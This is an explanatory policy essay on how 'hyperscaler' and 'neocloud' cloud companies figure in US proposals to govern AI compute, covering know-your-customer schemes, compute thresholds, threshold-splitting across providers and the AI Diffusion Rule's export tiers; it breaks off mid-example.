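# "Hyperscaler" and "neocloud" in debates about governing AI computing power

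## What the two labels mean and which companies they cover

"Hyperscaler" and "neocloud" are industry terms for two kinds of company that run data centers full of AI chips. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-center companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds are younger firms, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Both have large amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Developers get much of it through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is computing hardware rented over a network. US know-your-customer proposals also use IaaS as their legal category for clouds.

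Policymakers care about these companies because some of the most important AI developers own very little hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips. A government that wants to see or limit what such developers do can therefore write a rule for "the cloud", but which companies must obey it depends on how the rule defines that term. A definition based on AWS may leave out a chip-rental firm with a few thousand processors, while one covering anyone who rents out chips may leave out Meta, one of the world's four largest owners of AI compute.

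### Where the words come from

Engineers first used "hyperscale" to describe a data center architecture that keeps working as the operator adds servers, storage and network links to meet demand. People later applied the term to the companies that owned these data centers. There is no agreed size at which a company becomes a hyperscaler. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, covered 19 operators in its 2024 ranking, including search, social media, e-commerce and gaming companies. A later edition, *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, covers 21 and names Oracle among the leaders, which the 2024 ranking did not.

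"Neocloud" is much newer. In December 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis was still writing about "GPU clouds", after the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for AI work. In October 2024 the firm's Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, defined the AI neocloud as "a new breed of cloud compute provider focused on offering GPU compute rental". A year later Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), also at SemiAnalysis, wrote that GPU clouds had been called neoclouds since October 2024. Because the firm was dating the word to its own article, October 2024 is best read as the latest date by which the word was in use. By August 2026 it was ordinary business English, and Gerut (2026) opened a news story, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, with "Neocloud provider CoreWeave".

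### Disputed members

Four sources give three different lists of hyperscalers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper on using these companies to help enforce AI rules, lists nine: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent. The same nine lead the later ranking by Synergy Research Group. Patel and Nishball count only companies that sell AI cloud services, so they include Oracle and the Chinese cloud providers but not Meta or ByteDance. Epoch AI lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta "and sometimes Oracle".

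| Company | Heim and colleagues | Patel and Nishball | Epoch AI | Synergy Research Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Oracle | yes | yes | sometimes | yes |
| Meta | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Alibaba, Tencent | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ByteDance | yes | no | no | yes |
| Apple | yes | not named | no | yes |
| Baidu | not named | yes | no | not named |

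Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales depends on which companies the label covers. In several quarters of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-center revenue to "large cloud service providers". Epoch AI takes that phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and estimates that adding Meta would raise the share to about 60 percent.

Oracle, an old database company, now has very large capital spending, but it fits the description of a neocloud fairly well. It spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's capital spending for calendar 2025. It mainly rents its AI chips to others, and its largest cloud customer is OpenAI. It also leases its data centers, so most of its capital spending goes on computing equipment.

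Meta is hard to classify because it has a hyperscaler's scale but, Epoch AI reports, no cloud division. It buys cloud computing from other companies, including CoreWeave, which announced a deal with Meta in 2025 worth up to about $14.2 billion. For this reason, Heim and colleagues prefer the term "compute provider". It covers any firm that makes large amounts of compute available to customers or to its own AI teams, so it includes both Meta and CoreWeave.

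Nebius is a neocloud that grew out of the international assets of Yandex, the Russian internet company. According to *The AI Infrastructure Stack*, it relaunched as a "full-stack" AI cloud, which sells layers of software on top of the chips. That makes it more like a small hyperscaler than a firm that rents out bare servers. Nebius is listed on Nasdaq but headquartered in Amsterdam, so a rule based on headquarters could treat it differently from CoreWeave even where the two rent out the same chip.

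Nscale is British, but its nationality does not clarify much either. *Neoclouds* (measuredai) describes one of its projects, on a former bitcoin-mining site in Ward County, Texas. Nscale leases the site from an American landlord, and Microsoft is the customer. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale in 2026 and $35 billion to Lambda. These sums do not fit well with the view of neoclouds as a fringe of start-ups.

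Some analysts use "neocloud" even more broadly. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* counts OpenAI as the largest neocloud, while acknowledging that its business differs from the others'. OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, so this classifies one of the biggest cloud customers as a cloud provider. That may be reasonable for counting revenue, but it would cause confusion in rules about which companies must check which others.

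### Units: FLOP, FLOP/s and TPP

Rules about compute need a way to measure it, and two similar abbreviations are often confused. FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, like the miles on an odometer. FLOP/s is the number the hardware can perform each second, like the speed on a speedometer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, one H100 would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations in a day, though real workloads run well below the peak.

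US export rules use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP). It helps determine which chips need an export license, meaning government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or destination. The agency that issues these licenses is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100:

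1,979 × 8 = 15,832

An H100 chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Multiplying operations per second by bit length keeps the choice of number format from distorting the score. At 16 bits, the H100 does half as many operations per second as at 8 bits, but each counts double, so the TPP is the same. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000, and a thousand H100s have about 15.8 million.

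TPP is a rate, like FLOP/s, so an exporter can calculate it from a specification sheet before shipping the chip. Checking whether a customer has crossed a threshold in total FLOP requires knowing what they ran and for how long, and the cloud company is often best placed to know.

### How much compute each group has

Epoch AI measures chip ownership in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave, by far the largest neocloud, had about 852,000, or roughly 4 percent of the total.

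No one has published a full breakdown of the rest, but we can estimate it roughly by subtraction. Chinese owners had just over 5 percent and Elon Musk's xAI a little under 3. That leaves about a fifth of the world's AI compute for CoreWeave, every other neocloud, and the enterprises and research laboratories that buy their own machines. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips it cannot assign to anyone. If so, neoclouds together held between a tenth and a fifth of the total.

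Newer purchases suggest a larger role for neoclouds. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, reports from Nvidia's accounts that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-center products in the quarter Nvidia reported in November 2026, and all other customers bought $47.5 billion. Neoclouds' purchases were at most part of that $47.5 billion, since Nvidia's finance chief, quoted by Fortune (2026) on the same category a quarter earlier, says it also includes government-backed projects and companies' own data centers.

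The market looks most lopsided when measured by revenue. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS had 26 percent of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent, Google 16 percent and CoreWeave 2 percent. But that market includes ordinary hosting and storage, which AI rules don't target. Chip ownership is a better measure here, even though the estimate is a year old.

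### What differs from a regulator's point of view

According to Activant Capital, an investment firm, the big three sell every size of virtual machine in every region, while neoclouds typically offer a handful of GPU server types. This should make AI oversight easier at neoclouds, since nearly all their customers want AI chips. AWS first has to pick out those customers from the many who use it to run websites and payroll systems.

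A neocloud can also have only a few, very large customers. In *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*, Intrator told CoreWeave's investors that no customer made up more than 35 percent of the company's backlog of signed future revenue, down from 85 percent at the start of the year. He also claimed that nine of the ten leading model providers use CoreWeave. Even allowing for some salesmanship, a regulator could learn a good deal about frontier AI from one neocloud's order book.

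Compliance staff are harder to compare, and the closest evidence is about security. In theCUBE's *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, Nanos, who helps audit GPU clouds for SemiAnalysis, warns of significant security gaps among providers. A company's size probably matters more than its label. Patel and Nishball distinguish four "Neocloud Giants" (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius) from a couple of dozen emerging firms. Most of the emerging firms had little experience operating data centers, and had either fewer than 10,000 GPUs or none running yet. They are unlikely to have many export lawyers.

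The four largest hyperscalers all build large AI models of their own. When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's chips, there may be no outside customer to identify and no invoice to keep. A neocloud normally sells to AI developers that are separate companies, under contract. A rule that applied only to rentals would therefore cover more of CoreWeave's business than of Google's.

Google and Amazon also design AI chips, and Google's TPUs make it the largest single owner of AI computing power in Epoch AI's figures. Neoclouds mostly depend on Nvidia, both as a hardware supplier and as a large customer. Tunguz counts $32 billion in lease commitments that Nvidia has made directly with neoclouds.

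The two groups differ most in how they finance their operations. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centers out of operating cash, while neoclouds rely on lenders and, increasingly, on customers who pay in advance, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). This slightly oversimplifies the difference, since outside investors will own part of Meta's upcoming Hyperion data center. Still, CoreWeave's net interest expense in the third quarter of 2026 was $846 million, or 23% of its $3.661 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026). Interest payments that large leave a company less able to absorb a delayed license or the loss of a tenant.

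Hyperscalers also pay less than neoclouds for servers. Epoch AI's April 2026 methodology cites a SemiAnalysis finding that the difference is around 5 to 10 percent for servers with Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Hyperscalers were not passing the saving on to customers in October 2024, when Patel and Nishball described their rental prices as much higher than neoclouds'.

Both hyperscalers and neoclouds have data centers outside the United States. The 21 operators covered in Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland* had 1,360 hyperscale data centers at the end of 2025, only 580 of them in the United States. Many smaller neoclouds operate entirely outside the country, for customers who want their computing kept out of the US and China. A rule about where chips are located would therefore affect both AWS and a Malaysian start-up, though for different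 reasons.

### One chip, several providers

The two kinds of company also do business with each other. Microsoft, a hyperscaler and the world's second-largest cloud company, is the biggest customer of CoreWeave, a neocloud. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's $1.92 billion revenue in 2024, or about $1.2 billion, according to CoreWeave's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported by Fortune (2025). Another 15 percent came from a single unnamed customer. In 2025 Microsoft's share rose to about 67 percent, according to a passage from CoreWeave's annual report in *Primary documents*. That was about $3.4 billion of roughly $5.1 billion in revenue.

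Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents out some of its neocloud capacity to its own customers. For example, CoreWeave might own an H100 in a building owned by a landlord and rent the chip to Microsoft, which rents it to a software company that uses it to run a model for its users. CoreWeave may know only that Microsoft is its customer, not who is running the job, while Microsoft knows its own customer but did not buy the chip. Brokers can also be involved, since some of the marketplaces that Patel and Nishball describe match GPU owners with renters and own no GPUs themselves. A rule that places a duty on "the provider" therefore has to specify which of these companies it means.

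Epoch AI's ownership figures credit rented compute to the company that supplies it. The chips Microsoft rents from CoreWeave therefore count as CoreWeave's, and the hyperscalers' 71 percent share excludes whatever they rent from neoclouds.

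## 2023 and 2024: know-your-customer proposals for cloud providers

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over a network. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed closing this gap with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to verify who a client is and who owns it. The checks were also meant to show the government who was training the most powerful AI models, whether in China or in the United States.

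Egan and Heim preferred know-your-customer checks to a ban on Chinese cloud customers. An exporter cannot recall a chip after shipping it, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, and it knows how much compute each customer uses. They also thought a ban would reduce American cloud companies' market share and push China to build up its own supply.

### Counting chip-hours

The scheme begins with a compute threshold for each customer, measured in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models were that large in 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly, since better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less compute.

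Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total without seeing any code or data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s and keeps them at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is about 990 trillion operations per second:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

At that rate, the customer needs about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the main threshold the US government adopted later in October 2023. Heim and colleagues give a bigger example, with 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. By the same arithmetic, that comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so around 38,000 chips would have reached the threshold in the same 90 days.

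The compute billed to a customer is an upper limit on the amount used in the final training run, because developers also run experiments and discard some of the results. Egan and Heim estimate that total compute use is two to four times that of the final training run. A customer billed for 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter of that.

Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Before crossing it, the customer would have to give the provider its proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and details of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25 percent of it. The provider would check this information against government registries, keep records, and cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing these checks.

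Providers would also report to the government any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs include unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models need. Another is being on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled goods. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the customer's access.

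### Which providers would have to do this

Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low because few customers and few providers would be affected. The five providers they named (Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, AWS and Oracle) could all afford compliance, and none was a neocloud.

That looks dated now. The 852,000 H100-equivalents CoreWeave had at the end of 2025 could together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under four days at 40 percent utilization. In 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, also committed to very large orders from Nscale and Lambda, which Egan and Heim did not name.

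Their claim about cost is more convincing. An order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay. A neocloud with five huge customers has only five of these checks to do. The growth of neoclouds is a bigger problem for the regulator, which has more companies to supervise, some with very small compliance teams.

### What the provider can see

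In March 2024, Heim and colleagues went beyond identity checks and described four roles for compute providers. As a *securer*, a provider protects data centers and networks to prevent the theft of customers' models. As a *record keeper*, it stores information about customers and their compute use, which investigators could consult after an accident. As a *verifier*, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they declared. As an *enforcer*, it slows or stops the work of customers who break rules.

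How well a provider can do the last two jobs depends on what it can observe. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and found that they often already collect much of the relevant data for billing and machine maintenance.

| Information | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP address | Who the customer probably is | Customers can fake much of it |
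| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most compute the customer could have used | Does not show what the chips were doing |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Whether the job looks like training or inference | Customers can disguise it, but lose efficiency |
| Code, training data, model | What the customer is actually building | Providers normally cannot look |

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. Training on thousands of chips tends to keep them steadily busy, with regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, using data from a research computing center. They warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. The tests also did not involve customers trying to hide their activity.

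A provider also cannot tell from a power meter whether a customer used dangerous biological data or skipped a safety test. "Confidential computing" may eventually help by using a protected area of a chip to let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested it for this purpose. Until it is ready, a provider can close an account much more easily than it can block a particular model.

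### When the provider and the developer are close

These proposals depend on providers being willing to report their customers. When Google trains a model on its own chips, it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover internal use, so that a company cannot escape them by claiming to have no customer. They see a similar conflict of interest where a cloud company has close financial ties to an AI developer, as Microsoft had with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Both companies gain from fast progress and could agree to file false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and, in some cases, limits on the partnerships.

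Neoclouds mostly don't build leading models, which makes them look more independent than hyperscalers, but a neocloud can depend heavily on one customer even when neither company owns shares in the other. CoreWeave, for example, would be reluctant to report Microsoft, its biggest customer. A regulator would do better to look at a provider's ownership and revenue than at whether it is a hyperscaler or a neocloud.

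Hyperscalers have a conflict of interest when they rent chips to competitors. Google sells compute to Anthropic while building rival models, and a duty to verify Anthropic's work could give Google a reason to ask about it. Counting chip-hours limits this risk because Google already needs the counts for billing. More detailed checks would be harder to justify, and a provider should not decide on its own whether to suspend a rival's training run. Heim and colleagues recommend formal rules on when providers must cut access. They expect little effect on competition overall because the scheme would cover so few customers, but they warn that compliance costs could keep small providers out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers.

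### Splitting a run among three clouds

A customer can try to stay below the threshold by using several providers. If the 290-day run on 10,000 H100s were divided equally among three clouds, each provider would count about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the threshold and too little to trigger even the 50 percent warning.

The customer can train for about 97 days on the first cloud, save the unfinished model, and continue on the second and then the third, without connecting them. To address this, Heim and colleagues propose monitoring FLOP/s as well as total FLOP. Each provider would see a customer using compute fast enough to cross the threshold within a year, and could ask questions before the customer left. This would also flag innocent customers who just needed 10,000 chips for three months.

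Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting a training run among providers becomes impractical for larger models. Each new generation has typically needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need more than ten providers to stay below 10²⁶ at each. The growth of neoclouds makes it easier to find that many, but each would have to supply almost 10,000 H100s for 290 days, or the equivalent in newer chips. Most of the emerging neoclouds that Patel and Nishball counted in 2024 had fewer chips than that. The argument is good for very large runs but not for runs just above the threshold.

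The more direct solution is for providers to share customer information, so that someone could add up a customer's use across all three clouds. But the providers are competitors, and US antitrust law may restrict this sharing. Egan and Heim point to a precedent in cybersecurity, where US antitrust authorities stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Egan and Heim ask for similar guidance on compute, or protection in a statute.

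Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find which customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. It fails if a customer uses a different shell company at each cloud, which is one reason for checking beneficial owners. If providers sent the totals to a government office instead of to each other, they would avoid much of the antitrust problem, but the office would hold sensitive information about every large AI developer.

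### From proposal to draft law

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, on October 30, 2023. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, if its network was faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

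The cluster threshold equals the peak speed of about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, or 100,000 at 16-bit. The 10,000-chip cluster in the example is far below that threshold, even though it could train a reportable model in 290 days. Most small neoclouds would have been exempt, while CoreWeave and the hyperscalers would have had the same duty for clusters of the same size.

California's legislature went further in August 2024 with SB 1047, a bill mainly about developers of large models. It used the same speed threshold for clusters. When a customer rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's computing promptly. These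 duties would have applied to both American and foreign customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The federal proposal for cloud companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. It combined Biden's order with Executive Order 13984, a cybersecurity order that President Trump had signed in January 2021. It would require every US provider of IaaS to verify all its foreign customers, whether they rented 10,000 GPUs or one small server. Its definition of IaaS also included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers.

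Providers would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from all customers, then verify the identities of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners. The agency left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome to check. If a provider could not verify someone's identity, it would have to take steps such as monitoring the account more closely or closing it, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

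Providers would separately have to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The agency postponed the technical definition of those models, saying only that the definition might include a compute threshold.

The proposal treated hyperscalers and neoclouds alike, but it covered only computing power rented to customers, not internal use. Meta would have had no customer to identify when training a model on its own chips, but if it rented chips from CoreWeave, CoreWeave would have had to collect basic information about it. The proposal also excluded foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies. American resellers counted as providers, so both CoreWeave and Microsoft would have had duties when Microsoft rented out CoreWeave's chips. Resellers could adopt the original provider's customer-checking program by agreement.

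### Objections from large and small providers

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, asked the government to withdraw the proposal. It complained that nobody knew how many companies the rule covered. The government's low estimate was 25, but the coalition pointed to a census category that contains more than 17,000 hosting and data-processing companies.

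The coalition also disputed the government's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per identity check. It cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and up to 210 days on each review. Bank reviews are probably a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who rents a small web server, but a better guide for large AI contracts, where the cost hardly matters. The example run uses about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million even at an assumed $2 an hour. A $4,500 check would add very little to that bill, but it would cost far more than a $10 account could cover. Most of the objection about cost would therefore disappear if the full checks applied only above a high compute threshold.

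The Digital Chamber (2024), a blockchain trade group, described a different difficulty for some small companies: decentralized providers may have no direct relationship with their customers. A threshold would exempt most of them too, but not a marketplace that combined many small owners' chips into one large order.

Large companies also disliked the proposal's breadth. Microsoft had publicly called for KYC in AI in 2023, but in its comment it asked the government to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft and the small hosts disagreed about whether KYC was a good idea, but both thought this version would collect too much data.

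**Privacy.** To check only foreign customers, a provider must first find out which customers are foreign. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that companies facing fines of up to $250,000 per violation would verify everyone, including people starting blogs. Heim and colleagues reply that their narrower scheme concerns a few large corporations, and that privacy laws such as Europe's mainly protect individuals. This is mostly convincing, but beneficial owners are individuals too, and the information Egan and Heim suggest collecting includes their home addresses and dates of birth.

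The coalition also said that providers had no means of monitoring customers' workloads and could not know when someone was training an AI model. This seems too strong, given what providers told Heim and colleagues about the data they already collect. But the coalition was right about the draft definition, which depended partly on whether a model could assist cyberattacks, something providers cannot determine from billing data. A definition based on chip-hours would have been much easier to follow.

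Foreign customers who dislike the checks can rent from a non-American cloud, and the coalition expected many to do so. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen if the US acts alone. They want allied governments to adopt the same checks, with the threat of withholding American chips as a last resort. That threat has some force because foreign neoclouds mostly depend on Nvidia, but it makes a rule about cloud customers depend on chip export controls.

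A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded in September 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) also stressed the drawbacks of identity checks. It saw more promise in exempting providers that ran approved programs to detect abuse, if the government gave them time to set these up and a fair process before revoking approval. These criticisms matter less for large AI runs, because someone who needs 10,000 H100s has to negotiate for them, whereas a hacker can replace a cheap server in minutes under a new name.

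### What is left in December 2026

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had set reporting thresholds and prompted the AI part of the cloud proposal. The 2021 cybersecurity order remains in effect, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the emergency that supports it for another year from April 2026. The government could therefore still use that order to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

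The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized its proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an undated page that tracks the proposal, shows no final version. California's next major AI law, SB 53 of September 2025, placed its safety duties on developers and left out SB 1047's requirement that cluster operators check their customers. By late 2026 the US government was pursuing similar checks through export controls instead.

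### Inference and open weights

Egan and Heim designed their scheme around training and left inference for later work. This is a serious gap when a model has open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make it work. The original developer may have crossed the compute threshold in training the model, but someone who downloads it does not have to repeat that training.

A single server with eight H100s, running at 40 percent utilization, would need about 1,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Its user could do serious harm with a capable model long before any provider had a reason to check. Lowering the threshold enough to cover that server would bring back the costs and privacy problems of the 2024 proposal. Other safeguards would have to deal with small users of open models.

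Large-scale inference causes the opposite problem, because a company that serves a chatbot from 10,000 H100s will also use 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days without training anything. The provider would need network data or a declaration from the customer to distinguish this from training. Heim and colleagues suggest that data on inference compute could still be useful to regulators, because it indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. Cloud records could therefore help identify a very large deployment of AI agents, including one built on an open model, though the provider would still not know which model was running.

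## January 2025: how the AI Diffusion Rule sorted cloud companies

By 2024, US export controls on advanced AI chips covered much of the Middle East and Central Asia as well as China. Cloud companies had to apply for licenses to install these chips in those regions. In September 2024, BIS announced an alternative in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), which opened an older program to data center operators. BIS approves validated end users in advance, so they can receive controlled items without a license for each shipment.

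According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024), operators seeking approval might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers and security, and the host country would have to give the US government assurances about the technology. The program was voluntary and had a single category for data centers.

The AI Diffusion Rule divided cloud companies into two groups by where they had their headquarters. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Neither "hyperscaler" nor "neocloud" appears in the rule's explanation or its licensing provisions, which refer to chip owners, operators and IaaS providers.

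### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that varied by country. Analysts usually call the resulting groups of countries tiers.

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.
- **Tier 2** was everywhere else that was not under a US arms embargo. It included Malaysia, India and Singapore, but also Poland and Switzerland.
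- **Tier 3** was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. BIS would normally refuse licenses for these.

The rule treated companies according to their nationality as well as the location of their data centers, and a company's nationality was that of its ultimate parent. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, give the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

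A tier 1 company building in a tier 1 country generally needed no license, but it had to promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside tier 1 for training the most advanced models. These were models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not published the weights, except those weaker than the best open model.

### Routes into tier 2

A cloud company had four main ways to put chips in a country such as Malaysia. The H100 figures below are each TPP limit divided by 15,832, the TPP of one H100.

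| Route | Who could use it | Limit | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal VEU | Companies headquartered in tier 1 | 25% of the company's compute outside tier 1, and 7% in any one of those countries; US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States | Depends on the company's size |
| National VEU | Companies headquartered in tier 1 or 2 | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
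| Ordinary license | Companies headquartered in tier 1 or 2 | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or up to twice that if its government gave security assurances | About 50,000, or 100,000 |
| Small-order exception | Companies headquartered in tier 1 or 2 | 26.9 million TPP per company per year | About 1,700 |

Universal VEU status covered data centers everywhere except tier 3 countries. National VEU status covered one country, so a company needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. BIS set the national limits to keep each company's cluster about a year, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

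Chips exported to VEUs or under the small-order exception did not count toward a country's cap of 790 million TPP. Everyone using ordinary licenses shared that cap, and one customer could use all of it. Because the cap was measured in TPP, it allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. Patel and colleagues calculate that about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would have used up a country's three-year allocation.

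The small-order exception required no license, but the exporter had to ship directly to the chips' owner and notify BIS. Patel and colleagues call the exception a loophole because smugglers already tended to buy in small quantities. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, which would have stopped an honest company from using subsidiaries to exceed it, but not a smuggler who lied about who owned its shell companies.

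The rule was clearer than the 2024 know-your-customer proposal about chips that several companies share responsibility for. The chip's owner applied for VEU status and named the other companies involved in running the data center. If a different company operated the chips, it needed VEU status too. The percentage limits counted only chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Chips that Microsoft rented from a neocloud would therefore have counted toward the neocloud's limits.

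### Security and reporting

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out 19 paragraphs of conditions that VEUs had to meet. Data centers had to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

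A VEU also had to remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, and report most Chinese investment or debt. Staff with unescorted access to the data center needed background checks. BIS would consider the company's financial viability when it assessed the risk of foreign influence, which could have counted against a neocloud with large debts.

VEUs had to report twice a year how many advanced chips they had and where. A universal VEU also had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center, and 60 days before moving chips between countries. Only national VEUs had to provide lists of their customers. A Malaysian start-up therefore had to give BIS more customer information than Google did, presumably because BIS trusted companies from allied countries more.

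A VEU needed permission from BIS to train one of the most advanced models outside tier 1, or to rent out chips to a company from outside tier 1 for such training. Renting chips for inference was allowed, so a provider had to know enough about a large customer's work to distinguish training from inference. Patel and colleagues thought this would effectively end customer confidentiality on clusters of more than about 10,000 GPUs.

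### Three companies with the same plan

Suppose three cloud companies each want to open a data center in Malaysia with 10,000 H100s, or about 158 million TPP. That is nearly six times the annual limit for small orders, so each needs VEU status or a license.

A US hyperscaler owns 2 million H100s, nearly all of them in the United States. As a universal VEU, it could put 7 percent of them, or 140,000, in Malaysia, almost three times the total allowed to all ordinary license holders there. The new data center uses only half a percent of the company's compute, so it is well within the limits. The company mainly has to bring the site up to the security standard and notify BIS six months ahead, and it probably has the staff to do both.

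**A US neocloud** owns 30,000 H100s, all in the United States. It can apply for the same universal status because it is headquartered in the US, but after the expansion, 10,000 of its 40,000 chips, or 25 percent, would be in Malaysia. To stay within 7 percent, it would need about 143,000 chips in total. As a universal VEU, it could add only about 2,250 chips in Malaysia to its current fleet.

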